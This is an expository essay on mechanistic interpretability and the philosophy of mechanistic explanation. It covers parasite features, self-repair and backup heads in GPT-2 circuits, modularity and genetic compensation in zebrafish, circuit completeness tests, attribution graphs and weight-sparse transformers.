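The problem remains even if researchers are restricted to linear maps. Suppose a layer stores the gender of a sentence's subject as g (−1 for masculine, 1 for feminine) and the verb's grammatical number as n (negative for singular, positive for plural). Later layers use only n. For a sentence about one man, g and n are both −1. Changing g to 1 while holding n fixed does not change the verb.

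But a linear map can use the coordinates g and n − 2g. For the man, n − 2g is 1, so changing g to 1 while holding n − 2g fixed makes n equal 3, and the verb becomes plural. The network would then appear to use gender to choose between "is" and "are". As with total cholesterol, the effect of changing one quantity depends on what the experimenter holds fixed.

Sutter and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature, because it combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They found one for gender and verb number in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear change to only two coordinates. They also proved that rotations alone can produce parasite features, under stricter conditions.

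The addition example seems to be another case. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues could change its answers as if they were changing the carry. But within the two coordinates, one direction separated sums with a carry from those without, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. When they ablated both coordinates, accuracy was still 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after ablating two random ones.

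The small drop after ablating these coordinates is good evidence that the model doesn't need them to add. But Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components might have compensated, so the drop doesn't prove that the model never uses these coordinates. Such self-repair makes it harder to detect a false abstraction by ablation.

For claims about attention heads, researchers can restrict the maps further by letting each high-level variable stand for a fixed set of whole heads. Intervening on a variable then means overwriting those heads, and the frozen weights determine how everything else responds. A change to one head can no longer count as an intervention on another. The simple model's equations must therefore account for backups and erasers, or they will give wrong predictions when those components respond.

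Even a successful match is not conclusive. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, consider it necessary but not sufficient, partly because one network can match several algorithms. They instead test whether two networks share an interpretation, without specifying the interpretation. For the indirect object task, they made ten variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then compared the variants' internal representations. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two families.

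The method can therefore detect broad differences between models. But it assumes that altering components outside a circuit leaves the circuit's interpretation unchanged, which is itself an assumption that roles are modular. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a large interaction between the circuit and the other heads in GPT-2 small, which is a reason to check this assumption for each circuit.

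## Mechanistic explanation of systems whose parts are not independent

Living things often keep working after they lose a part, and philosophers of biology disagree about how to explain such systems in terms of their parts. In 1962, Herbert Simon argued that people can understand a complex system only if it is nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. His example was a building where heat spreads quickly within each room but slowly through the thick walls between rooms. Over a short time, one can predict a room's temperature while almost ignoring the other rooms. *Emergence in the brain, Part I* observes that much of neuroscience, from studies of brain damage to brain imaging, treats the brain as nearly decomposable.

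William Bechtel and Robert Richardson turned the idea into a research procedure called decomposition and localization. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013), in *Evolution and Modularity*, summarize it roughly as follows:

1. Researchers choose one thing the system does, such as recognizing objects.
2. They divide it into simpler operations that would together produce it.
3. They divide the system into physical parts.
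4. They match the operations to the parts, and if this fails, they revise either division or their description of what the system does.

Near-decomposability requires parts to interact weakly. Localization requires each operation to have a part, or a definite set of parts, that performs it.

### Parts that one can change separately

Woodward's modularity condition requires only that one can change the parts separately, so they may interact strongly. Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, gives the example of a match, which lights when struck only if oxygen is present. Striking and oxygen interact, but if someone lit the match in another way, the burning match would still start a fire and the fire would still boil water.

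Woodward treats modularity as a feature of descriptions that comes in degrees. A description of the brain in terms of "emotion" and "judgement" might be far from modular, while one in terms of single neurons might be more modular. A less modular explanation is less mechanistic, but it can still be an explanation.

### Mutual manipulability

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a criterion, called mutual manipulability, for identifying which parts of a system help to produce a given behaviour. Changing the part's activity must change the system's behaviour, and vice versa. For example, a brain region would qualify if damaging it impaired memory and giving the person a memory task made it more active.

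The first of these tests can fail when another part compensates for the one removed. The removal then changes nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the removed part is irrelevant, even though it normally contributes. The second test might still detect that part, because it is active while the system works. Both tests can miss a dormant backup. To find one, Woodward proposes disabling the main part and then varying the suspected backup.

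Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, report that Craver's theory also met decisive criticism for other reasons. Craver and colleagues (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, now treat such experiments only as evidence that something is a working part. On their account, it is a working part because of its "causal betweenness", roughly its place on the causal path between the mechanism's input and output. A part that others can replace may have such a place in the intact system, so finding no effect when it is removed no longer implies that it is irrelevant.

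Statistical methods face a similar problem, because many programs that infer causes from data assume that a cause and its effect will be correlated. Boone, in *Robustness and Modularity*, gives an example in which eating fish raises both omega-3 and mercury levels, and their effects on the risk of dementia cancel exactly. Such cancellation may be common in organisms that actively keep a function stable, although the assumption is usually defended on the grounds that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. Boone adds that compensation usually works only up to a point, so a large enough disturbance will reveal the dependence.

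### A zebrafish gene

Biologists often study a gene by knocking it out (disabling it in the DNA) and looking for changes in the organism. According to Boone, the philosopher Sandra Mitchell estimates that up to 30% of knockouts have little or no visible effect, while other estimates are 10 to 15%.

Some of these knockouts have effects that nobody has noticed. Mice without one hormone receptor seemed normal in a long series of tests, until researchers made them swim and noticed that they stayed wet unusually long. Their fur held nearly twice as much water as normal because certain glands were not working properly. When the German Mouse Clinic examined more than 80 knockout lines with standard procedures, it found previously unknown effects in 95% of them. The percentage of apparently harmless knockouts is therefore a poor estimate of how often organisms compensate.

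*tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* describes a case with better evidence of compensation. The researchers first reduced the activity of the gene *tmem33* in zebrafish embryos without changing the DNA, which is called a knockdown. They used a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that binds to a gene's RNA and interferes with production of the protein. The embryos' blood vessels and kidneys developed abnormally. The researchers then bred fish with a mutation that cuts the protein short. These mutants had normal vessels and kidneys and survived to adulthood.

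The morpholino might have damaged the vessels by affecting some other gene. To check, the researchers injected it into the mutants too. If the damage had nothing to do with *tmem33*, the mutants should have suffered as much as other fish. But certain arteries grew significantly longer in the injected mutants than in injected fish with one or two working copies of the gene. This suggests that much of the damage in normal fish came from the loss of *tmem33*, and that the mutants had compensated for it.

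*Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) traces reports of compensation for a knocked-out gene back to 1969, in yeast. It also describes an earlier zebrafish study of the gene *egfl7*, which found compensation in mutants but not after a knockdown. *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* (2026) recounts later experiments showing that the breakdown of the gene's faulty RNA, rather than the loss of its function, triggered the compensation. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* (2024) found that mutations in a zebrafish gene linked to Alzheimer's disease increased the activity of two related genes. The increase required the breakdown of the faulty RNA and did not depend on the amount of the original protein.

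Biologists call this response transcriptional adaptation. *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* (2025) lists evidence for it in worms, silkworms, mice and human cells, but describes the exact trigger as still debated. The 2026 study of wild yeast found no evidence of it there.

Suppose transcriptional adaptation also protects the *tmem33* mutants. A simplified model needs four variables: T for the working protein, D for the breakdown of faulty RNA, A for the activity of the compensating genes, and V for normal vessels. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The equations for the last two are

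A = D

V = the larger of T and A

| Embryo | T | D | A | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Knockdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutant given the morpholino | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutant without the compensating genes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a prediction of the model. A researcher who knew only about T and V would find that the relation between them holds after a knockdown but fails in the mutants. When all four variables are included, the same two equations fit the first four rows.

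In this model, the mutation is not an intervention on the protein in Woodward's sense, because it also affects the vessels by a route that bypasses the protein. In another zebrafish gene, *fn1a*, one mutation cut the protein short but left the RNA at about 25% of its normal level. *A genetic modifier links integrin α5 to the phenotypic variation* (2025) describes an attempt to block the bypassing route, transcriptional adaptation, by deleting the start of the gene, including the region that switches it on. This reduced the RNA to about 0.5%, although some transcripts from the rest of the gene were still detectable.

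### Redundancy, degeneracy and reorganization

A gene can be redundant with another, meaning that it can replace it, without compensating for its loss. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* describes fish that lacked the gene *smyd1b* and developed a muscle disease. Artificially raising the activity of a closely related gene, *smyd1a*, cured them, but the fish did not raise it themselves.

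Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001) called it "degeneracy" when structurally different components perform the same function. Redundancy in the narrow sense involves copies or near-copies. Boone separates both from reorganization, in which several parts change what they do. For example, a spare carburettor gives a car redundancy, but the car would have to reorganize to run as a diesel after a spark plug broke and convert its petrol into diesel fuel.

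Woodward considers redundancy compatible with modularity, as in the case of the two riflemen. Woodward's example of a failure of modularity is a hypothetical gene network drawn by the biologist Ralph Greenspan. Removing one gene changes connections throughout the network, including those that did not involve that gene.

### Causes without modularity

Mitchell argues that some real gene networks behave like Greenspan's. If knocking out every copy of a gene has no visible effect, she says, the network may have reorganized so that the remaining genes interact differently. Such a network is not modular, and an experimenter can't infer its normal structure from the knockout. Mitchell agrees with Cartwright that a system can contain real causes without being modular. She concludes that biology needs a new account of causation, and that no single set of experimental methods will suit all complex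 systems.

The zebrafish case supports part of this argument. The gene *tmem33* helps to build vessels in a normal embryo, but a researcher who studied only the mutants would have missed this. However, the evidence for its role came from a knockdown, which is an ordinary intervention, and if the four-variable model is right, the relations between genes did not change in the mutants. The case shows that a knockout can mislead, but it gives no reason to adopt a new account of causation.

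Boone objects that Mitchell gives up modularity too soon. In Boone's view, many systems that seem to reorganize use feedback, and their parts have separate roles for a short time after a disturbance. A spider that has just lost a leg walks badly because it still moves the others as if it had eight. It then gradually learns to walk differently.

Boone's main example comes from Swensen and Bean (2005), who studied Purkinje cells, large neurons that help control movement. These cells fire in bursts that depend on sodium flowing into the cell. When Swensen and Bean used a toxin to block sodium channels, the cells kept bursting even after losing up to about half their sodium conductance. Each electrical spike became smaller, which reduced the outward flow of potassium by about half and nearly restored the balance between inward and outward flow. In mice lacking the gene for one type of sodium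 channel, the cells compensated differently. They let in more calcium, and their potassium current responded less to it.

Boone considers both cases modular because all the changes are effects of the intervention. This argument is convincing for the toxin, since the potassium channels followed the same rule at a new voltage. In the knockout mice, though, the rule relating calcium to potassium current had changed, so a model with a fixed equation for that relation would fail. Adding a variable for how strongly the current responds to calcium could repair the model, but it isn't enough to point out that the knockout caused the change. Boone accepts that systems can appear non-modular over long periods.

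Feedback does not explain every case either. In the zebrafish model, the compensating genes respond to RNA breakdown rather than to poor vessel growth, so there is no loop from the outcome back to its causes. Boone's conclusion still holds for this model, but for a different reason.

Experimenters can sometimes interrupt feedback. *The Manipulated Mechanism* (Goodman-Wilson, 2011) discusses the voltage clamp, which Hodgkin and Huxley used to study how neurons fire. The voltage across a neuron's membrane affects the currents through it, and these currents change the voltage. The clamp holds the voltage at a chosen value, so experimenters can measure the currents separately. Experimenters had to understand something about the feedback loops before they could break them.

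### Causal and constitutive modularity

Mitchell and Boone disagree about whether the causal relations in a system stay the same. A separate question is whether anyone can work out how each part contributes to what the whole can do. Ylikoski, in *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, illustrates the difference with a glass. We explain why the glass broke by citing a cause, such as a blow, but we explain why it is fragile by describing its constitution, meaning its molecules and their bonds.

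Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen apply modularity to both causal and constitutive explanation. Causal modularity is essentially Hausman and Woodward's condition. A system is constitutively, or functionally, modular if one can infer how changing one of its operations would alter the capacity that the operations make up. They argue that evolution can produce systems that lack constitutive modularity.

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's example is Robby, a simulated robot that collects cans on a grid of 100 squares and sees only its own square and the four next to it. It has no memory, and a list of 243 digits determines what it does in every situation it can encounter. They started with random lists, repeatedly combined the most successful ones, and added occasional random changes. The best robots eventually scored about 480 points, compared with 440 for one programmed by a person.

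Evolved versions of Robby sometimes left a can in place as a marker while they checked the neighbouring squares for others. They also followed the walls when much of the grid was empty. Neither strategy had its own set of digits, and changing one strategy affected how well the other worked. Adding a few walls to the grid made the score collapse.

Robby's rules are easy to alter separately, because changing one digit leaves the other 242 rules unchanged. But the effect on the score depends on the rest of the list and on the grid. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen compare this design with connectionist models of the mind, which explain abilities by networks of simple units. Critics distrusted those models partly because they lacked a clear hierarchy of subtasks. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen accept that a person with a computer could still understand Robby, since the computer can calculate the effect of any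 change, so the limit they describe applies to unaided people.

They also note that biological networks often do have recognizable modules. In experiments by Kashtan and Alon (2005), networks tended to evolve modules when their goals kept changing but always consisted of the same kinds of subgoals.

The zebrafish model is much easier to understand than Robby. Whether losing T matters depends on A, so T makes no fixed contribution to the embryo's ability to grow vessels. Still, anyone who knows both values can predict the result. This satisfies Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's definition of constitutive modularity, which requires only that the effects of a local change remain traceable.

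Kuorikoski's earlier reply to critics of modularity, *Varieties of Modularity for Causal and Constitutive Explanations* (2008), argues that explanatory models describe particular causal structures, never a whole system. Models of different structures can have different modularity properties, which determine what each can explain. The simple equation V = T is adequate for embryos without faulty RNA and explains why a knockdown harms them, but it can't explain why the mutants are healthy.

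Knockout experiments also mix the two kinds of question. Ylikoski points out that the experimenter changes part of an embryonic cell but examines the capacities of the adult, after a long causal process. If the mutant is healthy, we learn that an animal can grow up healthy without the gene, but the gene may still play a role in animals that have it.

### Dynamical and network explanations

*Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* (Silberstein and Chemero, 2012) defines mechanistic explanation by decomposition and localization, and argues that some explanations in neuroscience violate both. Defenders of mechanistic explanation must then either stretch the concept to include these explanations or accept them as counterexamples. A sequel, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences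 2.0*, attributes the violations to features of living systems, such as parts that depend on context and constraints that act on the whole.

One alternative is a dynamical explanation, which describes how the state of the whole system changes over time. It may show that many starting points lead to the same end state. Another is a network explanation, which relies on the general pattern of connections. For example, some kinds of network keep working when they lose connections at random, whatever their parts are made of. Woodward accepts both as real explanations because they identify what would have made a difference to the outcome.

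Woodward's most persuasive example comes from the philosopher John Dupré and concerns the spindle, the structure that separates chromosomes when a cell divides. Many processes help form the spindle and constantly modify one another. If one fails, the others still produce a normal spindle without a distinct backup switching on, so a list of parts and their separate jobs would explain little.

This approach works less well for *tmem33*. Describing normal vessels as an end state that embryos reach from many patterns of gene activity would explain why the mutants are healthy, but not why the knockdown embryos, which also lack the protein, have abnormal vessels. Explaining that difference would require including the breakdown of faulty RNA and the genes that respond to it, which is the kind of detail that decomposition supplies.

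The need for a dynamical model doesn't by itself show that decomposition has failed. *Getting over Atomism* criticizes Silberstein and Chemero, among others, for concluding that parts have no separate functions just because they depend on context. Matthiessen, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Systems Biology*, makes a similar case for gene regulatory networks in single-celled organisms, where biologists use mathematical models to build and test proposed mechanisms.

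### Changing the grain or the range of a model

If a description of a system is not modular, a finer description may be. Adding D and A made the zebrafish model modular. Strand and Oftedal, in *Causation and counterfactual dependence in robust biological systems*, propose a coarser model instead. If a single variable represents *tmem33* and its compensating genes together, the vessels depend on that variable in every row of the table. But the coarse model doesn't show that a knockdown lowers the variable while a mutation leaves it unchanged.

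One can also limit a model to the conditions under which its relations are stable. In the study of the Alzheimer's-related genes, human nerve cells compensated only early in their development, and the researchers found no compensation in the adult zebrafish brain. A model without the compensating link could therefore be accurate for the adult brain but wrong for the embryo.

These remedies make it hard to prove that a system has no modular description, since someone can always propose another variable. Woodward treats whether a system is modular as an empirical question, and expects that the best explanation of some systems will not be modular. Adding a variable is more than a convenient repair if it lets us correctly predict the result of an experiment not yet done. For the zebrafish model, such an experiment would be to disable the compensating genes in the mutants and see whether their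 vessels fail.

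## What a circuit explanation can claim when roles depend on context

Researchers who propose a circuit may be making any of five claims. For each claim, the table gives an example from the indirect object task, the condition under which the claim holds, and an experiment that tests it.

| Claim | Example | Condition | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Head 9.9 copies the name it attends to | The head keeps its weights, and its input encodes names in the same way | Inspect the weights, or vary what the head reads |
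| Normal contribution | Head 9.9 raises the score for "Mary" | The contribution is similar across ordinary prompts | Measure direct effects in intact runs |
| Necessity | The model needs the three name movers | No other component makes up for their loss | Ablate them and let later layers respond |
| Sufficiency | The 26 heads are enough | The 26 heads keep their roles when the others are missing | Ablate every other head |
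| Response to damage | Without the name movers, the score falls by 5% | The assumed relations between roles hold for every removal in a stated range | Make the same removal in the circuit and the full model |

With frozen weights, a component gives the same output for the same input even when other components are changed, which is most of what a claim about its function requires. Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a missing one, can't refute a claim about what a component normally contributes, because that claim concerns only intact runs. Claims about whether a component is necessary or sufficient, or how much damage its removal causes, depend on what the remaining components do when something is missing.

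### Faithfulness and completeness

Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model when they ablate everything outside it. The full model's average margin was 3.56, and their circuit of 26 attention heads fell 0.46 short, keeping 87% of it. But they ablated only attention heads in this test. When they ablated every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit is sufficient only if the MLP layers keep working.

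Faithfulness can't detect a missing backup. Suppose a model has two separate chains of components, C₁ and C₂, and either one alone produces a score of 3. A researcher who has found only C₁ has a perfectly faithful circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike to the same damage. For any set K of components in the circuit, they define

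incompleteness = |score of the circuit without K − score of the full model without K|

A complete circuit has low incompleteness for every possible K. In the example, removing C₁ from the circuit leaves nothing, so the score is 0. Removing it from the full model leaves C₂, so the score is still 3. The incompleteness is the difference, 3, which is as large as the original score.

The 26 heads have too many subsets to test, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or one whole group, such as the name movers. They then searched for bad cases by adding heads to the removed set K one at a time, and found sets with incompleteness up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's margin. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody has explained why they cause such large differences.

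A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers differed from the full model by only 0.1. It was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, perhaps because leaving out heads that oppose the right name offset other losses. But after whole groups of heads were removed, the full model did much better than the smaller circuit. Adding the backups therefore made the circuit better at predicting the effects of the removals that its labels suggest, but not in the worst cases, where the two circuits did about equally badly.

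A sufficiency test can also restore components instead of ablating the rest. Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on corrupted prompts and copied in the outputs of selected heads from clean runs. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads all recovered 96 or 97% of the clean margin on average, and the smallest contained only name movers. Three heads were enough because their saved outputs came from a clean run, in which the S-inhibition heads had already directed their attention to the right name. Those outputs are therefore enough to restore the answer, but the three heads could not produce them alone.

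### Completing a circuit for one kind of damage

Gong and colleagues avoid searching through millions of subsets by testing only the removal of the three name movers. They measure how far the margin drops when they remove these heads from the full network and when they remove them from a circuit running alone. The difference between the two drops is the circuit's incompleteness. They started with a circuit that lacked the backups and added eight heads at a time.

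| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Starting circuit | 0.47 |
| Starting circuit and eight random heads | 0.50 |
| Documented circuit | 0.30 |
| Starting circuit and the top eight heads by conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
| Starting circuit and the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal | 0.18 |

Conditional co-ablation roughly halved the incompleteness. It also did slightly better than the documented circuit, although the 0.06 gap is only about twice the variation between prompt samples. This is further evidence that Wang and colleagues' list of backups is imperfect.

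The lowest score doesn't identify the best explanation, because different sets of heads can produce a similar fall in the margin. Gong and colleagues therefore removed each set together with the name movers, and compared the result with that of removing the name movers and the documented backups. The margins differed by 0.99 for the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, and by 1.71 for the heads with the largest effects after the removal. But 0.99 is large when the intact margin is 2.57, and eight random heads did only slightly worse, at 1.24. The chosen heads had a clearer advantage over random ones when Gong and colleagues compared the probabilities of all possible next words.

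They repeated the completion test for induction heads in eight other models. Their additions beat random ones in all eight, but beat the models' next strongest induction heads in only five.

### Paths that standard searches miss

Automated methods for finding circuits usually rely on noising. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains what noising misses by treating connections between components as logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. Noising one input of an OR gate changes nothing while another is intact, so these methods can miss that input.

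| Gate | Inputs found by noising | Inputs found by denoising | Inputs needed to preserve the behaviour | Inputs to remove to destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All | None or one | All | Any one |
| OR | None or one | All | Any one | All |
| ADDER | All | All | All | All |

A search that removes connections one at a time keeps one input of each OR gate, and the order of the search determines which one. Two runs can therefore find different faithful circuits for the same behaviour. A gradient method finds neither input, because neither has an effect while the other is present.

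Chen and colleagues searched for connections using both noising and denoising. They classified a connection as OR if only denoising found it, as AND if only noising found it, and as ADDER if both did. In GPT-2 small, they compared the combined circuits with circuits of the same size found by noising alone. Removing the combined circuits from the model did more damage on all three tasks, and repeated searches produced more similar circuits. On the indirect object task, the connections in an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, while those in an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions.

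This is good evidence that standard searches leave out alternative paths, but weaker evidence about how many there are, because the share of OR gates depended heavily on the search method. The classification may also depend on which corrupted prompts are used, as the gap between noising and denoising effects does. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are no more faithful than the usual ones.

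They also use "completeness" more narrowly than Wang and colleagues do, to mean that performance collapses when the whole circuit is removed. This tests only one of the possible sets K. The indirect object circuit passes a test of this kind, since ablating all 26 heads made the model favour the wrong name. But it fails the broader test, because searches found sets whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently.

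Ablating components one at a time can reveal little about the effect of ablating them together, as Ye (2026) shows in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*. Ye trained ten small networks, each with 16 attention heads and four MLP layers, to sort lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists than they had seen in training. Some components had large gradients but seemed unimportant when ablated. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

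The joint loss was 14 times the average loss from removing a single component. Ye describes this as 14 times what the individual results predict, but removing several components should do more damage than removing one. Ye counted about 3.5 such heads per network. If the joint ablations removed those heads, the single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the actual loss was about four times that. The joint losses also ranged from 10 points in one network to 73 in another.

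The accuracy figures don't establish Ye's conclusion that the components compensate for one another. A list counts as correct only if every number in it is right. Two ablations could each lower the right answer's score without changing the output, but together make the output wrong, even if no other component changed its contribution. Either way, ablating components one at a time would not have shown that these matter.

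### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

Another approach is to hold some of the interacting parts fixed. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* to describe how a model reached one answer on one prompt. They train a substitute for the MLP layers that builds its output from features, only a few of which are active at a time. They also freeze the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values from the original run, so that the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features. The graph shows each contribution as an edge.

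Freezing the attention weights and shared divisors gives every edge a definite size, because the effect of one feature on another would otherwise vary with them. But the edges then describe a network in which the weights and divisors can't change. Suppose a feature has a value of 2 at one word, and a head passes it to the end of the sentence with an attention weight of 0.5. The edge has a size of 1, and in the graph, doubling the feature raises this to 2. In the unfrozen model, doubling the feature might also raise the attention weight to 0.7, which would make the contribution 4 × 0.7 = 2.8.

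The graph also can't show why a head attended to a word. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the three letters trace back to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has hardly any influence. They suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting where the model attends.

They tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given 92. Most of their results roughly agreed with the graphs. However, they kept the attention weights frozen in these tests too, so the agreement doesn't show that a graph predicts what happens when those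 weights can change.

Without corrections, the largest substitute that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer model predicted the same most likely next token as the model on only half of the test prompts. For each attribution graph, they add correction terms that make the substitute's output match the model's exactly on that prompt, but they point out that this doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. They compare the corrected substitute to an approximation that is accurate near one point and gets worse further away. An attribution graph is therefore better evidence of what features contribute on a prompt than of what the model would do without them.

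### Training models with fewer connections

Researchers can also train a model whose parts have fewer ways to affect one another, instead of simplifying the description. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. On average, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

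The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections in total, so even in this small circuit, most of their connections are to components outside it.

Gao and colleagues tested whether a circuit was sufficient by replacing everything outside the circuit with average values, and whether it was necessary by ablating it and leaving the rest intact. Ablation severely damaged performance, which is evidence that no complete backup existed elsewhere in the network. Gao and colleagues did not systematically test whether the parts of a circuit keep their roles when other parts are missing.

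Gao and colleagues used one circuit to predict a failure on new inputs. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average. As predicted, the full model closed long nested lists with too few brackets, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Wang and colleagues had made a similar prediction from the indirect object circuit, which relies on detecting the repeated name. When they added a sentence that repeated the other name too, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. Still, both cases show that role labels can predict mistakes on unusual text when every component is intact.

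Weight-sparse models still have redundant and shared components. In the bracket circuit, Gao and colleagues removed some apparently redundant components by hand and scaled up the others to compensate. They warn that treating redundant components as one unit can hide real complexity. In circuits for harder tasks, some components also had other roles. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that researchers could explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one by one, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

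The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce frontier models, but they suggest using small sparse models to learn what kinds of circuit to look for in larger ones.

### Unstated assumptions

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists do. One assumption behind activation patching, which they call "pathway exclusivity", is that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits. This is false for the name movers, because removing them activates the backups.

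A review of ten well-known interpretability papers found that none had a section setting out the assumptions its causal claims depend on. Six discussed some of these assumptions, and four stated none. In five papers, the researchers treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and in three more they did so in part.

The audit is small, and Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves. They also report that none of a further 30 papers had a section on assumptions, but this adds little, because they classified those papers from titles and abstracts, which would seldom mention such a section. They also criticize Wang and colleagues for not addressing parallel paths, which is somewhat unfair because Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads and devised the completeness test in response.

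Lin and Liu recommend that researchers list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. For a circuit, researchers could ablate the main heads under two conditions, one where later components can change in response and one where they are frozen, and report both results.

### Does partial repair matter?

Rushing and Nanda expect important heads to stand out despite partial repair. In a hypothetical example, one head has a direct effect of 2 and the next most important has 0.3. If repair hides 70% of the first head's effect, ablating it still has an effect of 0.6, so it stays at the top. The ranking changes only if repair is nearly complete, as at 95%, where ablating the first head would have an effect of only 0.1.

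Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, when the network fully repairs the loss of that effect. A circuit explanation can claim that such a component contributes in normal operation, but not that it is necessary, because the network still gives the same answer without it.

Partial repair matters more for someone who wants to edit a model. A developer who deleted the three name movers to stop GPT-2 small from naming the indirect object would find the behaviour almost unchanged. To predict this, the developer would have to know how the backup and negative heads respond. Knowing which paths are alternatives could also help with edits. Chen and colleagues suggest that when one task needs a connection and another needs it removed, a developer could safely cut it if the first task has another path, but they leave testing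 this to future work.

A prediction about edits also has to specify how large they are. Asiaee simplified a network that recognizes handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. In each test, Asiaee replaced some of these units' values with their values on another image, in both the original and simplified networks. The two networks gave the same answer 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.
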